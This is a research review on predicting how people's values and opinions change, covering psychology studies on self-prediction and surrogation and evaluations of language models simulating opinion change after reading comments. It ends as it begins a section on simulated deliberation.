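People and simulators should forecast values by giving a probability for each possible answer, because a single number can hide an expected change. Ana is now at 5 on the nine-point scale. If she puts 100% on 5, she expects to stay there. If she puts 50% on 3 and 50% on 7, she expects to move 2 points but doesn't know in which direction. Asked for a single number, she might say 5 in both cases.

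We can score these forecasts by squared error, as with forecasts of whether someone will change their mind, but here we add up the squared errors for all nine points of the scale. Lower scores are better. Suppose she ends up at 7. The forecast that gave 5 a probability of 1 scores 1² + 1² = 2, and the forecast that gave 3 and 7 a probability of 0.5 each scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If she stays at 5, the first forecast scores 0 and the second scores 1.5. On average, people get the best score by stating the probabilities they believe, so they have no reason to hide their uncertainty by choosing a number in the middle.

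Spreads matter even more for forecasts of populations. Suppose a thousand people are at 5 today, and each is equally likely to move to 3 or to 7. A simulator that gave its best single guess for each person would predict that everyone stays at 5, when about half will be at 3 and the rest at 7. The average would be right, but a policy designed for people at 5 might suit no one.

Developers can get a spread of answers by running a simulator many times, but the variation between runs may reflect random output rather than real uncertainty about Ana. They would need to check the spread against many people's later answers. About 20% of the answers to which the simulator gave a 20% chance should turn out to be right. The spread should also be at least as wide as the week-to-week variation in people's answers, since that variation will still be there in ten years.

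None of these studies asked people for a full set of probabilities, so we don't know how accurate those probabilities would be. Judging by the students who expected to improve, people would probably underestimate the chance of changes they would now consider to be for the worse.

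## How well people predict their response to situations and arguments they have not met

The students who predicted their values a year ahead were making predictions about a life they already led. Ana's month of study could put her in unfamiliar situations, such as visiting a slaughterhouse or arguing with a pig farmer. If someone asked her today whether she would speak up if she saw a worker kick an animal, she would probably say yes. Psychologists have tested predictions like this by staging a situation for some people and only describing it to others.

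### A racist remark

In an experiment that the psychologist Kerry Kawakami and colleagues published in 2009, each volunteer waited in a room with a Black student and a white student, both actors. The Black student bumped into the white student and left the room. The white student then made a racist remark about him. When the Black student came back, an experimenter asked the volunteer to choose one of the two as a partner for solving anagrams.

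Other volunteers only read about the scene or watched a video of it. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Why racial prejudice persists*, 75% of the readers and 83% of the viewers predicted they would choose the Black student. But most people who had been in the room chose the white student: 63% according to YFile, York University's news service, or 71% according to the Yale magazine. The people in the room also reported little distress.

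Yale Daily News reported a more forgiving explanation from the psychologists Smith and Mackie. People who imagined the scene may have thought of themselves as egalitarians, while those in the room thought of themselves as cooperative research participants with a task to finish. If so, the forecasters were partly wrong about which role they would be in, and a fuller description of the situation might have helped them predict their own behaviour more accurately.

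### Money for someone else's pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 electric shocks. They could pay up to £1 to weaken each shock, and paying the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, they could multiply what they had left by a random number from 1 to 10. The participants had met the other volunteer, who was an actor, and had felt a mild shock themselves. They then watched what they believed was live video of the actor's hand. On average they kept £12.52, and all of them kept some of the money.

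Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do. On average they said they would keep £1.53, and only 7% said they would keep anything.

But the two groups answered slightly different questions. People who read the description said whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. The average and spread of their answers match what we would get if 24 people gave up all their money and two kept all of it. In the real task, people could compromise 20 times, and they paid about 37p per shock on average. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the researchers asked.

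FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three more hypothetical versions, each with new people. One was a longer description, and another took people through all 20 decisions on a computer. The third also had them meet the actor and feel the sample shock, so only the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more money at each step, and in the last version they kept about as much as people in the real experiment, although with groups of 15 and 20 people the study could easily have missed a difference of £3.

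FeldmanHall and colleagues conclude that people make more realistic hypothetical choices when they have less to imagine. That seems plausible, but the match between hypothetical and real choices could also be a coincidence. People in the last version may have kept the imaginary money because imaginary shocks hurt nobody.

The researchers had also asked 88 people whether others would be more or less willing to inflict harm when it was real than when it was imagined. Most (74%) expected people to keep less money when the shocks were real, but people kept more.

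### Mice, and then people, in place of the trolley

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a version with mice. They told 192 students that a very painful shock would hit a cage of five mice in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to a cage with a single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Only 16% of the students did not press the button, whereas 34% of another 83 students, who read about the same situation, said they would not press it.

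So people were more willing to harm one mouse to spare five than the hypothetical answers suggested, whereas people in Cambridge were more selfish than theirs suggested. A simulator couldn't correct both errors by assuming that people behave worse than they say they will. The students' doubts may also have affected the result, since on average they were 55% sure that no shock would come. Most still felt uncomfortable about the decision, and excluding the 12 who were completely sure did not change the main findings.

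The experiments described so far all compare different people, so they reveal only average bias. Bostyn and colleagues also had some data on individuals, because one to two weeks before the mouse experiment the 192 students had rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one victim for several in ten written dilemmas. Each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing the real button by 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. Among the students who only imagined the mice, the figure was 2.14.

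Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. Evans and Brandt pointed out that the difference between 1.35 and 2.14 was not statistically significant. Bostyn and Roets accepted this in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019) and replied that the study had too few people to test it. We calculate from the published statistics a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the real button, which is compatible both with no relationship and with one as strong as in the imagined version.

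The written dilemmas were also a poor test of self-prediction, because students had to say what was appropriate rather than what they would do, and none of the dilemmas mentioned mice. Colman, Gold and Pulford make a related objection in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*: the study can't show a gap between judgement and behaviour, because nobody asked the students for a moral judgement about the mouse dilemma itself.

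In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a larger experiment led by Bostyn, 794 participants had to decide whether to let two volunteers receive a real, painful shock or redirect it to a third. The participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier, so this study also compares each person's hypothetical and real choices. Their hypothetical answers "moderately" predicted their real choices, according to the paper's abstract, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

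Each participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn writes that the first choice gave no information about the second. Two unrelated choices would still match two-thirds of the time if one option got about 79% of the choices in each round (0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67). Many participants could explain why they switched, so the switching was not just noise. By the second choice, some of the people they were deciding about had already suffered and others had not.

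Someone who said he would give up the whole £20 and then kept £12 predicted his behaviour badly, but after thinking it over, he might still stand by what he said and be ashamed of what he did. Whether to treat what people did in these studies as the right answer therefore depends on what a simulator is supposed to predict. A simulator of Ana should discount her good intentions if it is supposed to predict her behaviour, but those intentions may be some of the best evidence it has if it is supposed to predict her reflective view.

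### Making up one's mind sooner than expected

Ana may also misjudge how she will respond to information. Klein and O'Brien (2018), in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, showed people up to 40 paintings in the same style and asked them to say when they had decided whether they liked the style. Other people saw small pictures of all the paintings, looked at one properly, and predicted how many they would need to see to decide. The table shows this and other experiments from the paper.

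| What people were judging | Predicted | Actual | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A style of painting (paintings seen) | 16.29 | 3.48 | No |
| A vegetable juice (small cups drunk) | 3.62 | 1.50 | No |
| Someone who keeps doing badly (bad results, up to 10) | 5.25 | 3.46 | No |
| Someone who keeps doing well (good results, up to 10) | 5.50 | 3.35 | No |
| A daily email of cat videos (days, up to 5) | 3.41 | 2.98 | Yes |

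Klein and O'Brien suggest that the gap arises because people picture themselves weighing the evidence patiently and don't realise they will start reacting to the first piece. Boredom probably doesn't explain it, because people had to sit through the whole task no matter when they decided.

The email study is the only one in the table that followed the same people, and it found the smallest gap. About a fifth of the participants had made up their minds on the first day, before the researchers asked for predictions, so the comparison covers only the 88 who were still undecided. FORRT's *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, an entry in a replication database, lists one attempt to repeat the research, which succeeded.

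People were much better at predicting which way they would decide. Of those who predicted, 73% expected to like the paintings, and 74% of those who saw them did. These are group averages, but they suggest that people can correctly predict their verdict while misjudging how they will reach it.

Ana might plan to read twelve books before settling on an answer but settle after three. Settling early did little harm with the paintings, which were all much alike. But the ninth book might contain an argument that the first three did not mention, and she might read it with her mind already made up. She could still change her mind, since the participants only reported when they first felt sure.

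### What discussion does to people's opinions

Deliberative polls are closer to Ana's month of study. A sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed three large polls of this kind in *Beyond Polarization*. Two of them, about virtual worlds and generative AI, had control groups that only answered the two surveys.

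The researchers wanted to know whether discussion moves everyone in the same direction or changes who agrees with whom. Suppose Ana starts at 5 and Ben at 4. If both rise by a point, Ana is still ahead. If Ana falls to 4 and Ben rises to 6, they have swapped places. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures this over every possible pair of participants:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

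It is 1 if nobody changes places and 0 if a pair is as likely to switch order as to keep it.

| | Only answered the surveys | Took part in discussions |
|---|---|---|
| **2022 poll** (6,342 took part) | | |
| Typical τ | 0.296 | 0.248 |
| Pairs in the same order | 65% | 62% |
| **2023 poll** (1,529 took part) | | |
| Typical τ | 0.385 | 0.327 |
| Pairs in the same order | 69% | 66% |

We calculated the percentages from τ. They exaggerate the reordering somewhat, because if two people gave equal ratings in only one of the surveys, their order in that survey was random. Discussion changed people's relative positions on nearly every question (69 of 71 in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second), but this effect was small compared with the reordering when people just answered the same survey twice. Most of the reordering therefore came from noise or from changes of mind unrelated to the discussions.

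Goyal and colleagues take the extra reordering as a sign that people were reconsidering their positions. That is probably at least partly right, but τ would also fall if discussion left people more confused. Either way, a simulator given only the average effect of discussion could not predict which people would change places in the ranking.

The third poll had no control group, but the researchers had transcripts of its discussions. A language model rated how far each of 6,232 statements supported the proposal under discussion, from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour). In rooms where the average rating was half a point higher, opinion moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who had not spoken on the subject, the difference was about 0.6 points.

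The organisers had assigned people to rooms at random, so this suggests that a person's later opinion depended partly on who else was in the room. It isn't proof, because the briefing material might have changed people's minds before they spoke.

Goyal and colleagues report no forecasts by the participants, so we can't tell from the polls whether people could have predicted how their own views would change. None of the studies discussed so far compared people's predictions of how a discussion would change their view with how it did. Such a comparison would be the most direct evidence on Ana's forecast of 6.

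### Experiences that nobody can imagine beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences are beyond our power to imagine, however hard we try. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is mainly about choices, such as whether to have a child. Applied to forecasts, the argument goes like this:

1. We can find out what some experiences are like only by having them. Someone who has always lived in a black-and-white room cannot work out what it is like to see red.
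2. Some of these experiences also change what we value. Becoming a parent is Paul's main example.
3. How such an experience changes our values depends on what it is like for us.
4. So we cannot find out what we will value afterwards by imagining the experience.

Paul's own conclusion is about rational choice. People usually make a big decision by imagining what each outcome would be like for them and picking the one they like best. In these cases they can't imagine what the outcomes would be like, and it is also unclear whether they should judge them by their current values or by the ones they would have later.

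The first premise is convincing for colours, but many experiences are only partly new. Ana has never toured a slaughterhouse, but she has seen films of one and knows what blood smells like. The experiment with the imaginary £20 suggests that making a hypothetical situation closer to the real one can make people's answers more realistic, even if one essential part is missing.

The third premise may fail for some of the changes Paul has in mind. If nearly all new parents come to care more about their child's safety than about their careers, a couple can predict this about themselves without knowing how parenthood will feel. The argument is stronger where the same experience affects people differently. For example, a slaughterhouse tour might turn one visitor into a vegetarian and reassure another that the animals die quickly.

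An obvious reply to Paul is that we can ask people who have had the experience. Suppose 200 people who rated animals' interests at 5 toured a slaughterhouse, and a month later 120 of them were at 7 and 80 were still at 5. Ana could then give herself a 60% chance of ending up at 7, without imagining anything. (Psychologists have tested how well people predict their own reactions from other people's reports.)

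Paul objects to this reply. She argues that facts about other people do not tell you what an experience will be like for you, and that someone who bases such a personal choice on statistics is no longer really choosing from her own point of view. This is a serious worry about deciding to have a child, but it matters less for a forecast, which only has to be accurate, whether it comes from imagination or from data.

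The statistics can still mislead. The 200 visitors may have signed up because they already had doubts about eating meat, in which case Ana would be less likely to change than they were. Records also can't help with experiences nobody has had, such as the centuries of reflection described in some proposals for advanced AI. But Paul's argument rules out only one way of predicting a change of values, and a simulator that relies on other people's records doesn't use it.

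### When the answer depends on the order of the arguments

Ana's view after her month of study depends on what she reads, and perhaps on the order she reads it in.

Suppose she is at 5 and will hear eight arguments, four for giving animals' interests more weight and four against. Each one moves her by a point. If she added them all up, she would end at 5 whatever the order. But suppose she makes up her mind for good once she reaches 3 or 7.

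| Order | Ana's rating after each argument | Final view |
|---|---|---|
| The four arguments for come first | 6, 7, then no change | 7 |
| The four arguments against come first | 4, 3, then no change | 3 |
| Alternating, starting with one for | 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5 | 5 |

There are 70 ways to order four arguments for and four against. Ana ends at 7 in 27 of them, at 3 in another 27, and at 5 in the remaining 16. Her average is 5, but that is the least likely of the three results. If nobody has yet chosen the order and all 70 are equally likely, even a perfect forecaster could predict her final view correctly at most 39% of the time (27 in 70). Once somebody fixes the order, the forecaster could be right every time.

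In this example the first arguments have the most influence, but in other cases the last ones could. Suppose instead that each argument moves Ana halfway towards the position it supports. If she hears a case for 9 and then a case for 1, she goes from 5 to 7 and then to 4. In the opposite order, she goes from 5 to 3 and then to 6.

Both examples are invented, and the deliberative polls do not show how strongly real people's views depend on order. The second round of electric shocks shows that a choice can depend on what has already happened. Klein and O'Brien found that participants decided early, which suggests one way order could matter, but those participants were not comparing rival arguments.

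If order does matter, the question of what Ana would think after hearing all the arguments may have several correct answers. One option is to specify the order, which gives a single answer but makes whoever chooses the order partly responsible for that answer. Another is to give a probability for each answer across many orders. A stricter option is to count a view as her reflective view only if she would reach it in every order. In the example with eight arguments, she would then have no reflective view.

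Researchers could measure how much order matters by giving the same arguments to similar people in randomly chosen orders. If people who heard different orders ended up no further apart, on average, than people who heard the same one, a forecaster could ignore order. A developer can run a simulator through all 70 orders, which nobody can do with Ana. The results would apply to her only if the simulator were as sensitive to order as she is, and checking that would also require the experiment with real people.

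## When others predict a person better than the person does

Ana could predict how a slaughterhouse tour would make her feel by asking someone who has just been on one how they felt, and assuming she would feel the same. Psychologists call this surrogation, because the other person stands in for Ana's future self. It uses nothing she knows about herself, but in some experiments people who relied on it predicted their feelings better than people who imagined the experience.

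### A stranger's rating of a speed date

Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, sent female students on five-minute speed dates, each with one of eight men. Beforehand, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, from 1 to 100. Some women saw a photograph of the man and a short profile listing his height, home town, favourite film and so on. Others saw only how another woman had rated her own date with him. Each woman then saw the information she had missed, so they all had both kinds before the date.

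Predictions based on a stranger's rating had errors 49% smaller than those based on a profile, according to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009). The analysis covers only 25 of the 33 women who took part, presumably because the first woman to meet each of the eight men had no earlier rating to use. With about a dozen women in each group, the true improvement could be much smaller or larger than 49%.

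In a second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story and believed that another student would use it to sort them into one of three personality types, but the researchers gave all of them the worst type. Its description said that people of this type are usually left by their partners for someone more suitable. Before getting the result, half of the students read descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about being given this one. The other half made the same prediction knowing only how one earlier student had felt about it, and their errors were 63% smaller.

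These are skill scores of 0.49 and 0.63, with imagination as the baseline. But the women had little to base their imagined dates on, since a photograph and a favourite film give a poor idea of how a conversation will go. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* adds that the women enjoyed their dates more than they had expected. A stranger's rating may therefore have helped partly by showing that speed dates are quite pleasant, rather than by showing which men were good company.

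The ratings may also have changed how much the women enjoyed their dates. A woman who read that someone else gave the date 80 might enjoy it more. Showing the rating to both groups doesn't solve this problem, because if it pulls everyone's enjoyment towards 80, the women who had predicted about 80 will look more accurate.

The personality experiment shows less about individuals than its larger improvement suggests. All 88 students got the same bad news. One earlier student's reaction could correct their predictions on average, but it could not help predict which of them would take the news worse than others.

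People expected the opposite result. Of the women who went on the dates, 75% thought the profile would have been the better guide to the date they had just had, and 84% thought it would be the better guide to a future date. Another 63 students, who had only heard about the personality experiment, mostly thought the descriptions would be more useful than another student's reaction.

### When a stranger is a good guide

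Bownds (2009), in a blog post about the paper, quotes its explanation that surrogation predicts better than imagination when people react similarly and imagine inaccurately, and worse when their reactions differ and they imagine accurately.

We can make this more exact. Suppose people's reactions to an event vary around the average with a variance of σ², and that Ana and a stranger are two people picked at random. The difference between their reactions then has an expected square of 2σ². If Ana's imagined reaction has an average bias of b and an additional error with variance v, copying the stranger is more accurate when

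2σ² < b² + v

Averaging n strangers' reports changes the left side to σ² × (1 + 1/n). Suppose reactions have a standard deviation of 15 on a 100-point scale. Copying one stranger's report then gives a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of about 21 points. Averaging ten reports reduces it to about 16, but no number of reports can bring it below 15, because the remaining error comes from how Ana differs from the average person.

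If Ana's own predictions are 20 points too high on average, with a further random error of 10, her typical error is √(400 + 100), or about 22. One stranger's prediction is slightly more accurate. But someone who knew about the constant bias could subtract 20 from her predictions, leaving an error of 10, which is smaller than any number of strangers could achieve. A developer with records of past predictions should therefore correct Ana's own forecast rather than discard it.

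In *Pleasure by Proxy* (Lambert, 2010), Gilbert imagines asking two random people to rank every possible human experience from best to worst. He predicts that the lists would overlap by 99%, since everybody prefers ice cream to gall-bladder surgery. He may be right, but agreement on how experiences rank leaves open whether a stranger's report can predict that Ana will mind the slaughterhouse more than Ben will. Gilbert accepts that surrogation, or relying on another person's report, is a poor strategy where reactions vary widely, though he thinks such cases are rare. He also says the report has to be recent, because people are bad at remembering how happy they were.

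According to the passage that Bownds quotes, people's emotional reactions are very similar around the world, but their beliefs and opinions are very different. The argument for surrogation is therefore weaker for Ana's views than for her feelings. Suppose that people who start at 5 on the importance of animals' interests move up by an average of 1 point after a month of study, with a standard deviation of 2. Copying one of them would give Ana a typical error of 2.8 points, compared with √(1 + 4), or about 2.2, if she predicted no change. She would need reports from several people for surrogation to be more accurate than predicting no change.

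### Getting people to use other people's reports

In everyday life, people usually know something about an event and about how others reacted to it. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, tested how people use both kinds of information to predict their own happiness. They asked 591 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine a diagnosis and predict how happy they would be a year later, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. Others were told only that they had "a medical condition" and that ten people with it had an average happiness of 6.5, the real average for a sample of kidney patients. A third group got both. The last row of the table shows how happy the students were at the time.

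| | Average | Distance from the patients' 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the description | 3.83 | 2.67 |
| Prediction from both | 4.36 | 2.14 |
| Prediction from the patients' average | 5.69 | 0.81 |
| No-change forecast | 6.8 | 0.3 |

Knowing the patients' happiness ratings improved the predictions, but the predictions of people who also had the description moved only a fifth of the way from 3.83 to 6.5. All three groups would have been more accurate if they had predicted no change. Nobody in the study became ill, so this test assumes that the students would have reacted much as ten real patients did.

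Walsh and Ayton suspected that people already had vivid ideas about kidney disease, so they invented an illness called piciloma. They told some people that patients' average happiness was 3, others that it was 5, and others that it was 7. Among people who were told nothing else about the illness, predicted happiness rose from 3.95 to 5.85 as the patients' average rose from 3 to 7, or about 0.48 points per point. Among people who also read about the symptoms, it rose by only 0.21 points per point.

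The figure was almost the same, 0.49, when Walsh and Ayton said that the average came from 1,000 patients, which people have less reason to distrust than an average from ten. It was also 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 21, which they used to check whether the ends of the shorter scale had restricted people's answers. So people gave other patients' experience about half the weight it could have had, and about a fifth once they had something to imagine.

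Some caution about other people's reports makes sense, particularly if there is only one or Ana knows she is unusual. Caution is harder to justify when the reports are averaged over 1,000 people and she knows nothing else about the illness.

Other studies support the main finding, though much of the work comes from the group that proposed surrogation. Walsh and Ayton describe an earlier experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson in which people received a prize and then did a tedious task. People who knew what the prize was predicted their feelings badly, apparently because they thought about the prize and forgot the task, while those who knew only how an earlier participant had felt predicted accurately. A University of North Texas thesis (Burkman, 2012) found that other people's reports significantly improved predictions when participants had no description of the event.

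*Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) found that a friend's advice about what someone would like was sometimes no better than knowing how a stranger had felt. Most people assume that a friend's reaction is the better guide. The finding is also surprising if friends have similar tastes, as Gilbert and his colleagues had argued. Perhaps the ways friends resemble each other matter little for the things in these experiments. The team's project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, mentions the same result, and a replication with Korean participants.

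### Predicting behaviour from what most people do

Another way to predict Ana is to start from the base rate, the share of people who do a certain thing in a certain situation. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked whether people think they are kinder than their peers because they are too cynical about others or too flattering about themselves. The study compared people's predictions about themselves and about others with what people did. The table shows its results and those of a later experiment on helping, as Dunning reports them.

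| | Predicted for self | Predicted for others | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Helping to pick up spilled puzzle pieces, when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Helping to pick them up, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

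In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. In every row, people predicted others' behavior more accurately than their own, although their predictions about others were still too generous.

Epley and Dunning explain this by saying that people use base rates to predict others but are reluctant to apply them to themselves. In the puzzle-piece example, people correctly expected others to help less in a group. They predicted a difference of 22 percentage points, and the real difference was 27. But they expected no difference in their own behaviour. They seem to have understood how groups affect people but thought of themselves as exceptions.

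A forecast based only on the base rate can be hard to beat. Of the students, 83% said they would buy a daffodil and only 43% bought one, so at least 40% were wrong about themselves. A forecast that nobody would buy one would have been wrong about 43%, but it would not have helped the charity decide whom to ask.

In one of the voting studies, students' predictions of whether they would vote separated voters from non-voters only slightly better than strangers' predictions did, even though self-knowledge ought to help more with this than with forecasting overall turnout. Each student gave a stranger five pieces of information, such as how interested they were in the election. The strangers' predictions correlated at 0.48 with who voted, and the students' own predictions at 0.51. The students' average forecast was much worse than the strangers'.

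In other studies that Dunning describes, people who knew a person well predicted that person's future better than the person did. Room-mates and parents were better than students at predicting how long the students' relationships would last. Colleagues' and supervisors' ratings predicted surgeons' exam results better than the surgeons' own ratings did, and peers' ratings predicted early promotion in the navy better than self-ratings did. The navy result is the least convincing, since promotion depends partly on what other people think of you.

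The 2007 thesis *Individuals rely more on dispositional information when making affective forecasts for others* found a similar pattern for emotions. Its participants made less biased forecasts of others' feelings than of their own.

The behaviour in the table is mostly generous or public-spirited, which gives people a reason to flatter themselves. The bias also depends on culture. At a summer school on Mallorca, Spanish children gave away about as many sweets as they had predicted, but British children gave away many fewer.

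If Ana says she would speak up about a worker who kicked an animal, a simulator predicting her behaviour should take into account how many people in that position do speak up. It might also take into account how many of them had said they would, since Ana's statement is weaker evidence if everyone says the same.

### Which traits other people judge better

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person*, proposes that whether friends judge a trait better than the person does depends on how visible the trait is and how much people care about having it. People should be the best judges of their own anxiety, because much of it is invisible to others. Friends should be better judges of intelligence, because people care too much about being intelligent to judge their own accurately. Both should do about equally well on talkativeness, which is easy to see and matters less to people's self-image.

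To test this, Vazire compared people's ratings of themselves with ratings by their friends and by strangers, and checked them all against how people behaved in a series of tests. The results followed the predicted pattern. Writing for the Association for Psychological Science, she explains that some people overrated their own intelligence and looks while others underrated them, so self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality. Close friends and relatives often gave even higher ratings. Their ratings were much too high on average but still ranked people fairly well, with the highest going to those who deserved them.

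The evidence on visible behaviour is mixed. Kolar and colleagues found that acquaintances' ratings predicted behaviour in a laboratory better than self-ratings did in nearly every comparison, including assertiveness and talkativeness, according to the summary in W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*. Reporting on a later research project, Vazire concludes that overall people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better.

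Ana's forecast for her month of study involves both kinds of trait. She is probably the best judge of how much animal suffering already troubles her, especially if she rarely talks about it. Her friends may be better judges of how she responds to a good argument against her position, because most people want to be open-minded and her friends have seen her argue. A simulator built only from an interview with Ana would have only her account of both. Interviews with two or three of her friends might improve it most on the traits she has a reason to misjudge.

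### Facebook Likes and the problem of self-report

In 2015, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared how well computers and friends judge personality. Volunteers had answered a 100-item personality questionnaire, and the researchers trained a statistical model to predict their scores from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook. The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' scores, compared with 0.49 for ratings by a Facebook friend. The model needed about ten Likes to do as well as a work colleague and about 300 to do as well as a husband or wife.

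The standard of accuracy here was mainly the person's own answers. Suppose Ben rates his originality at 9, and his friends, who have heard his ideas elsewhere, rate it at 4. Even if the friends are right, this method scores them as wrong and a model that predicts 9 as right. Vazire's results suggest this will happen most with traits people care about. Such a test also can't show that a computer's ratings of people are more accurate than their self-ratings, because it treats the self-ratings as correct.

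The comparison also favoured the model in two other ways. The model was trained on thousands of people's self-ratings, so it could learn how people with certain Likes tend to describe themselves, whether or not those descriptions were accurate. Friends had no such training, and their ratings were noisier because they answered only ten questions.

Youyou and colleagues partly avoided the problem by also predicting outcomes such as substance use. The model's personality judgments predicted some of these outcomes better than people's own scores did. This is better evidence that a computer's judgments can contain information about people that their self-ratings lack, although many of the outcomes were self-reported too.

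Language models have since come much closer to matching people's self-ratings, with a correlation of 0.86 in the latest simulations by Park and colleagues, but this still measures accuracy against self-report. The same simulators could not predict people's choices in the games played for real money. So a simulator can describe Ana much as she describes herself without being able to predict what she will do.

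### Views for which there is no surrogate

In the speed-dating study, women in both groups predicted their own enjoyment, and the groups differed only in what the women knew when they did so. The results show that people can become more accurate about themselves when they get better information, so their accuracy isn't a fixed limit. The study does not quite show that somebody else can predict a woman's feelings better than she can.

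The voting study is stronger evidence. The strangers knew only a small part of what the students knew about themselves, but they came within 6 percentage points of the true turnout, while the students missed it by 29. If a forecaster with less information can be more accurate than the person, the person's accuracy is not a strict upper limit. A developer who wants to excuse a simulator for failing to predict Ana's reflective view because she failed too would have to argue that such a view differs from a vote or a feeling.

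Such an argument has some basis, since surrogates and base rates both depend on people who have already been through the same thing. Researchers could find such people for Ana's month of study by paying 200 volunteers to follow the same reading list. People ten years older than Ana are a poorer substitute for predicting her views in ten years, because they have lived through a different decade and may have started from different views. Nobody has spent centuries reflecting, so neither method is available for predicting what she would think after doing so.

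There may also be too few people similar to Ana. Suppose 200 people finish the month of study, but only six of them started at 5, grew up on a farm and had doubts about eating meat, as she did. The average of those six would be noisy, while the average of all 200 might mostly reflect people unlike her. A simulator could combine the two averages, giving more weight to the six if people with similar backgrounds respond alike. Researchers could check this by leaving out one volunteer at a time and predicting that person's final view from the others.

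For longer reflection, researchers could test whether changes in people's views during the first week predict their views after a month, and whether changes over a month predict their views after a year. Each step would provide some evidence about the next, but a forecast for centuries of thought would still cover far more time than anyone had lived through.

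## How well language models predict changed views

Researchers have begun to check language models' predictions against the answers of people who answered a question, took in something new and then answered again. The predictions tested so far are much less demanding than forecasting Ana's views after a month of study. In the experiment by Pohl and colleagues, people read only three Reddit comments between their two answers.

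### Three comments from strangers

The 391 British participants rated three statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree): everyone should receive a basic income, penalty shootouts are a good way to decide football matches, and drugs like Ozempic are a good way to lose weight. For each topic, a random half saw the opposite statement instead. The comments leaned one way or the other, or were fairly neutral.

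The six language models predicted each person's second answer from the first one, the same comments, and the person's demographics, short personality test and familiarity with the topic. The models' average absolute errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 steps. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-Mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer versions have since replaced all six.

Whether 0.64 is a good score depends on how far people moved, since that distance is the error of the no-change forecast. Pohl and colleagues plot the average distance but don't state it. They do state that the distances had a standard deviation of 0.87, which leaves the matter open. Both of these invented distributions fit that figure:

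| Steps moved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Error of the no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people move | 60% | 25% | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0.60 |
| More people move | 49% | 34% | 13% | 3% | 1% | 0.73 |

In the first case, all six models did worse than a forecast that nobody's views would change. In the second, skill scores ranged from −0.23 for the worst model to 0.12 for the best. The data are public, so somebody could settle this quickly.

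Average support for basic income fell by 0.43 among people who saw the statement in favour and by 0.36 among those who saw the one against. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted falls of 0.50 and 0.13, and Gemini 3 Flash predicted 0.54 and 0.05. Both models' predictions were closer than a forecast of no change, but they varied much more with the statement's wording than the actual falls did.

All six models changed their answers more often than people did, but usually by less. Pohl and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions tend to change an answer whenever the prompt mentions that it might change. Frequent small changes can make predictions less accurate than assuming that nobody changes. For example, if six people in ten keep their view and four move by two steps, predicting no change is wrong by 0.8 steps on average, while predicting that everyone moves one step in the right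 direction is wrong by 1.

The participants also ranked the comments by how convincing they were. The models' rankings were essentially unrelated to those of the people they were simulating, with average Kendall correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. People disagreed a lot about which comments were convincing, whereas each model tended to rank the same ones highly whoever it was imitating. Some of this failure may be unavoidable, because a person's age, job and ten answers about personality may not reveal which comment will sway them. Removing the demographics and personality scores from the prompt made no consistent difference to the forecasts of second answers.

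The first answer mattered much more. When the models had to guess it from the rest of the profile, they gave too few strong opinions, and all six models' second answers were then biased on average. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors can build up in a simulation with many rounds, because each round starts from the model's own previous output. They call this simulation drift. A developer who simulated Ana's month one day at a time would have her real answer only for the first day.

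Newer or larger models might do better. Pohl and colleagues also tested two families of open models at several sizes. In each family, the largest conventional model had the lowest absolute error (0.69 for Gemma 4 31B), but average bias showed no such trend.

### Agents that could not hear one another

Ana would also spend her month arguing with people who disagree. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tests whether simulated people respond to such arguments. Six agents, three on each side of a Korean policy question, discussed it for three rounds. By the end, between 41% and 50% of the agents had changed sides, depending on the model.

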